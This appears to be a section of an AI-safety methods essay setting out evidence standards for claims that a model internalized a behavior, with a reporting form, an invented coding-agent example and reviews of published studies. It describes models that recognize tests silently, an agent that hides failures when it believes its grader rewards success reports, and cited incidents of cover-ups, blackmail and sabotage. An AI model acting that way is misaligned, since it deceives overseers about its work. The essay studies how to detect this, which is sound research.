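| "Attention moved" | Both checkpoints read the same text. The paper states which tokens, heads and layers it averaged, reports the first token separately, and gives the absolute change with a margin of error |
| "This component contributes" | Removing or patching the component changes the behavior more than an equally large change to random components does, on prompts that played no part in choosing it |
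| "Training changed the behavior through this component" | The evidence in the row above, plus an exchange between the checkpoints from before and after training. Restoring the component's old state removes a stated share of the gain, and moving its new state into the old model transfers a stated share |
| "The behavior does not depend on this cue" | Paired prompts differ only in the cue, and the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect lies within a margin set in advance. A model built to rely on the cue fails the same test |
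| "The behavior is robust over this range" | A list of the kinds of situation in the range, with a separate upper bound on the failure rate for each, from tests that played no part in training or choosing the model |
| "The model internalized the behavior" | The behavior stops when the intended reason is absent. Tests exclude every rival explanation on a published list. The behavior is robust in situations that differ in kind from the training data, and it survives both argument and unrelated further training |

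A claim that a behavior doesn't depend on a cue needs evidence that removing the cue changes the behavior by less than a set margin. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough, because almost any difference is insignificant in a small enough sample. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and two studies each find that removing the cue lowers compliance by 1 point, with an uncertainty of 3 points in the first and 7 in the second. Neither difference is significant. The first study supports the claim because the drop is at most 4 points, but in the second the drop could be as large as 8 points, so the claim is unsupported.

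A claim of internalization has to pass every test on its list, so adding tests doesn't increase the risk of accepting a false claim. If the model relies on a listed shortcut, the claim passes only if the test for that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Repeating a failed test until it passes does increase the risk, and so does adding tests when researchers are looking for just one significant result among many.

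In the last row, "further training" excludes training that rewards the opposite behavior. If researchers also credit a training method with the result, they have to show that the earlier checkpoint lacked the behavior even when a prompt asked for it.

### When evidence about the model's internals is necessary

Nothing in the last row is about a component. Behavioral tests are enough if, for every rival explanation, researchers can create a situation in which it predicts different outputs. For example, the role and position rules predict different outputs when the user's message comes first.

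Researchers need evidence about internals when their claim is about a specific part of the model. They also need it when two explanations predict the same outputs in every feasible test. For example, a model might behave well only because it recognizes every test, and never mention that it does. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this problem with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. For a model that may recognize every test, measuring or changing its activations plays the role of the magnet. Researchers who do neither should list test recognition as an untested explanation.

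Evidence about the model's internals also helps when training rewarded the same outputs that the test counts as success, as long as the reward didn't target the internals too.

Evidence about a model's internals can't replace behavioral tests, because an effect measured on some prompts may not extend to others. Joshi and colleagues add that the features a sparse autoencoder finds may not be the only possible set.

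### An audit of unstated assumptions

Every causal claim about a model's internals relies on assumptions that connect the measured effect to the conclusion. For example, when patching a direction changes an answer, researchers usually assume the patch didn't work through a dormant pathway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) call these "identification assumptions" and check whether papers state them.

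They first examined 10 deliberately chosen papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test designed to show that an assumption was false, although three included a partial check. Five papers used a good score on some measure instead of explaining why that score would support a causal claim, and three more did this in part. The other two were about how such measures fail.

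Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same data and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were absent from a smaller one. This calls into question the assumption that there is a single correct set of features. Earlier papers had relied on that assumption without stating it when they attributed behavior to individual features.

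Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers, and again neither found a section on assumptions. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have found none even if all 30 papers had one. This part of the audit therefore adds no support for the finding, although Lin and Liu call it robust. The evidence that these sections are missing comes from the first 10 papers, which one person coded. Even if those 10 were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having such a section.

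Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions, which gives a Cohen's κ of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case, because clear statements would be easy to code. But a vague coding rule or the missing full texts could equally explain it.

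The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes. Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics, where papers routinely name the assumptions behind a causal estimate. They ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or only association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause.
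3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. Give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible contrary finding for each core assumption. (Their introduction asks for this for only one.)
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

### A one-page reporting form

The form below has fields for these five points and for what else an internalization claim needs. Researchers would fill in everything above "Results" before running the tests.

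| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording, and whether it concerns cause or association |
| Scope | Model, checkpoint, languages, kinds of task and sampling settings |
| Intended reason | The reason, and a situation in which it is absent |
| Comparison | The checkpoint from before training, or why it is unavailable |
| Rival explanations | Each one, with the result that would support it. Mark any that will go untested |
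| Strategy | The change to input, belief, activation or weights that separates the claim from each rival |
| Assumptions | A numbered list, with the evidence for each and a finding that would count against it |
| Thresholds | Pass marks and sample sizes, with the date of the decision |
| Controls | A model built to fail the test, and random changes of equal size for any internal intervention |
| Exposure | Any use of the test, or of similar data, in training or choosing the model |
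| Results | Every planned test, including failures and repeats, with margins of error |
| If an assumption fails | The weaker claim that would remain |
| Permitted wording | The strongest wording that the results support |

### An invented example: admitting failed tasks

Suppose a team trains a coding agent to admit when it has failed a task instead of reporting success. All the training tasks are short coding jobs, every failure produces an error message, and a grader rewards accurate reports. The team wants to claim that the agent internalized this behavior. They intend the agent to admit failure because the task failed, so it should not do so after a successful task. The example and its results are invented.

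The team lists five rival explanations. The agent may react to error messages, admit failure only in short coding tasks, behave well only when it suspects a test, or say whatever it thinks the grader rewards. It may also have already been willing to admit failures before training if someone asked.

For the tests with paired prompts, the team sets a margin of 5 percentage points. The expected margin of error is about

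1.96 √(*d* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the share of pairs in which the two versions lead to different reports. If *d* is 5%, then 400 pairs give a margin of error of 2.2 points. With 40 pairs it would be 6.9 points, and even a result of zero would not pass.

For the tests of breadth, the team wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5% in each group of tasks. With 300 different tasks in a group, it can allow 8 errors, since the upper bound on the error rate is 4.8% for 8 errors and 5.2% for 9. There are eight groups, because each of the four kinds of task is split into failed and successful tasks. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass all eight about 97% of the time. At a true rate of 2%, still well below the limit, it would fail in at least one group about 7 times in 10. Using 600 tasks per group would cut that risk to under 10%, but the team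 expects a rate near 1%, so it accepts 300.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the error message, 400 pairs of failed tasks | Effect within 5 points | Admissions fall from 97% to 95% (effect −0.2 to 4.2 points) | Pass |
| Add a harmless error message, 400 pairs of successful tasks | Effect within 5 points | False admissions rise from 2% to 3% (effect −0.7 to 2.7 points) | Pass |
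| Remove signs of a test, 400 pairs of failed tasks | Effect within 5 points | Admissions fall from 97% to 96% (effect −1.1 to 3.1 points) | Pass |
| Data analysis, web booking, document editing and long coding tasks, 300 failures and 300 successes each | At most 8 errors per group | 1 to 7 errors per group | Pass |
| User argues for ten turns that the task succeeded, 300 failed tasks | At most 8 retractions | 6 | Pass |
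| User proves that the task succeeded, 300 tasks | At most 8 refusals to correct the report | 5 | Pass |
| Fine-tune on unrelated summaries, then test on 300 failed tasks | At most 8 missed admissions | 8 | Pass |
| Ask the earlier checkpoint to report failures, 400 failed tasks | At least 10 points below the trained agent | 71% against 97% | Pass |
| Reverse beliefs about the grader and users, 300 failed tasks per copy | Grader gap below 10 points | 35 points (29 to 41) | **Fail** |

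A control copy of the agent was trained to admit failure only when it sees an error message. When the team removed the message, its admission rate fell from 96% to 12%, so the first test can detect the shortcut it targets.

For the last test, the team trained two copies on documents saying that the grader rewards something other than what users want. One copy learned that the grader rewards admissions while users want to hear about success, and it admitted 96% of failures. The other learned the reverse and admitted only 61%. Believing that the grader rewards reports of success made the agent hide many failures, even though it also believed that users wanted to know about them.

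The conclusion assumes that the documents had no other effect on admissions, or had the same other effect in both copies. The team could check this by asking both copies what counts as a failed task. If the answers differed, the test would be inconclusive, and the grader explanation would still be possible.

The team can write:

> In data analysis, web booking, document editing and long coding tasks, the trained agent misses fewer than 5% of failures. Removing error messages changes how often it admits failure by less than 5 points. But its admissions depend on what it believes its grader rewards, so we do not claim that it internalized admitting failure.

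The 61% suggests that something besides the grader keeps the agent honest. The team can report that figure, but it can't narrow its claim to "internalized, as long as the grader rewards honesty", because that also describes a model that only pursues reward. If the team retrains the agent to close the gap, it needs a new test of whether the agent is only pursuing reward.

### Three published studies against the standard

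Chen and colleagues meet only some of the requirements for claiming that attention moved, mainly because they give no margin of error, and none of those for a claim about a component. Their safety tests provide some evidence about how broad the effect is. If HIPO had taught the model to give system prompts more priority in general, adding a safety-oriented system prompt should have protected the HIPO model more than the original. On three sets of attacks, the prompt lowered the success rate by 20, 7 and 6 points in the HIPO model and by 18, 6 and 9 points in the original. The HIPO model started with lower rates, and its proportional reductions were larger on two of the three sets, so the result is mixed. The evidence supports saying that HIPO improved compliance on prompts like those in its training data.

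The study by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to meeting its row of the table. It supports the claim "training changed the behavior through this component" for Qwen3-8B on 90 competition problems, with a set of eight directions as the component. Exchanging all eight removed 75% of the gain, but exchanging only the direction from the model's average activations in one mode to its average in the other removed 22%, so a claim that named one "thinking direction" would be too strong. Zhu and colleagues also offer a reason why training had this effect. One update computed from the real rewards moved the original model slightly toward thinking mode, while an update computed with the rewards shuffled among answers to the same question moved it slightly away. The claim should be worded more weakly for the 1.7B and 4B models, because the exchange was not run on them. *Thinking Leakage* (2026), an audit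 from the month before, notes that an earlier study saw a related effect in Qwen3-4B and interpreted it as training unlocking latent reasoning. It objects that a model with a thinking mode already had access to that ability.

"Teaching Claude Why" supports a claim of improvement over a stated range, which consists of its honeypots and its broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that their models partly internalized the constitution. This is a reasonable hypothesis but would not qualify as a finding, because no test ruled out the possibility that the models were pursuing what a grader rewards. A range built around blackmail and similar scenarios also leaves out many other failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four further kinds in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

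### Objections to the standard

Small research groups may not be able to afford all this. The invented example takes about 7,500 runs of the agent and four additional fine-tuned models, and outside researchers often can't obtain the checkpoint from before training. Chen and colleagues left out two comparison models for Qwen3-8B because of limited computing resources. The standard does favor large laboratories for the strongest wording, but a group can always make a smaller claim and mark the remaining rival explanations as untested, which requires no further experiments. Useful work is also possible at small scale. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training on the reason for a behavior made the behavior generalize better in models of about 4 billion parameters. One of its tests was whether a habit of putting final answers in a box carried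 over from mathematics to other prompts.

A more serious problem is that a published test can become a training target. A company could train its model on conflicting documents about graders until the grader gap disappeared, and a small gap would then be weak evidence about the model's reasons. Researchers can publish the procedure for generating a test but keep the items private, ideally with an outside evaluator writing new ones for each model. This makes results harder for others to check, and it doesn't help if a company trains on the procedure itself. Readers can at least use the "Exposure" field to see which results to discount. Researchers can also fill in the forms with empty phrases. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk in their own proposal and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones.

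A skeptic could also object, largely correctly, that "internalized" adds nothing to "robust". On this view, the agent's failure with reversed beliefs only shows that its behavior isn't robust to certain beliefs, so a claim of robustness over a wide enough range would make "internalized" unnecessary. Under the standard, "internalized" is shorthand for a list of tests, and a paper with a short list would be clearer without the word. But the two words lead researchers to test different things. Researchers who want to show robustness will naturally add more kinds of task, and the agent would have passed all of them. Asking *why* the agent admits failures leads to the test it failed. "Internalized" also implies that the behavior should stop when its reason is absent, which a claim of robustness need not mention.

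The last objection is that interpretability tools may not be ready for the role the standard gives them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has worked better. Such translation tools already support Anthropic's production monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

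Lindsey also explains why such tools are increasingly needed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. Investigations of real incidents, including models' attempts to cover up disallowed actions, also often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

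The standard never requires a complete account of a model. Its two rows about components require ablation, patching and exchanges between checkpoints, which researchers can already do with suitable controls. The tools are least ready for cases that behavior can't settle, such as a model that recognizes tests without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.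 If such a tool finds signs that a model recognizes a test and an independent method confirms them, they support the rival explanation, but researchers still can't exclude that explanation if the tool finds none.
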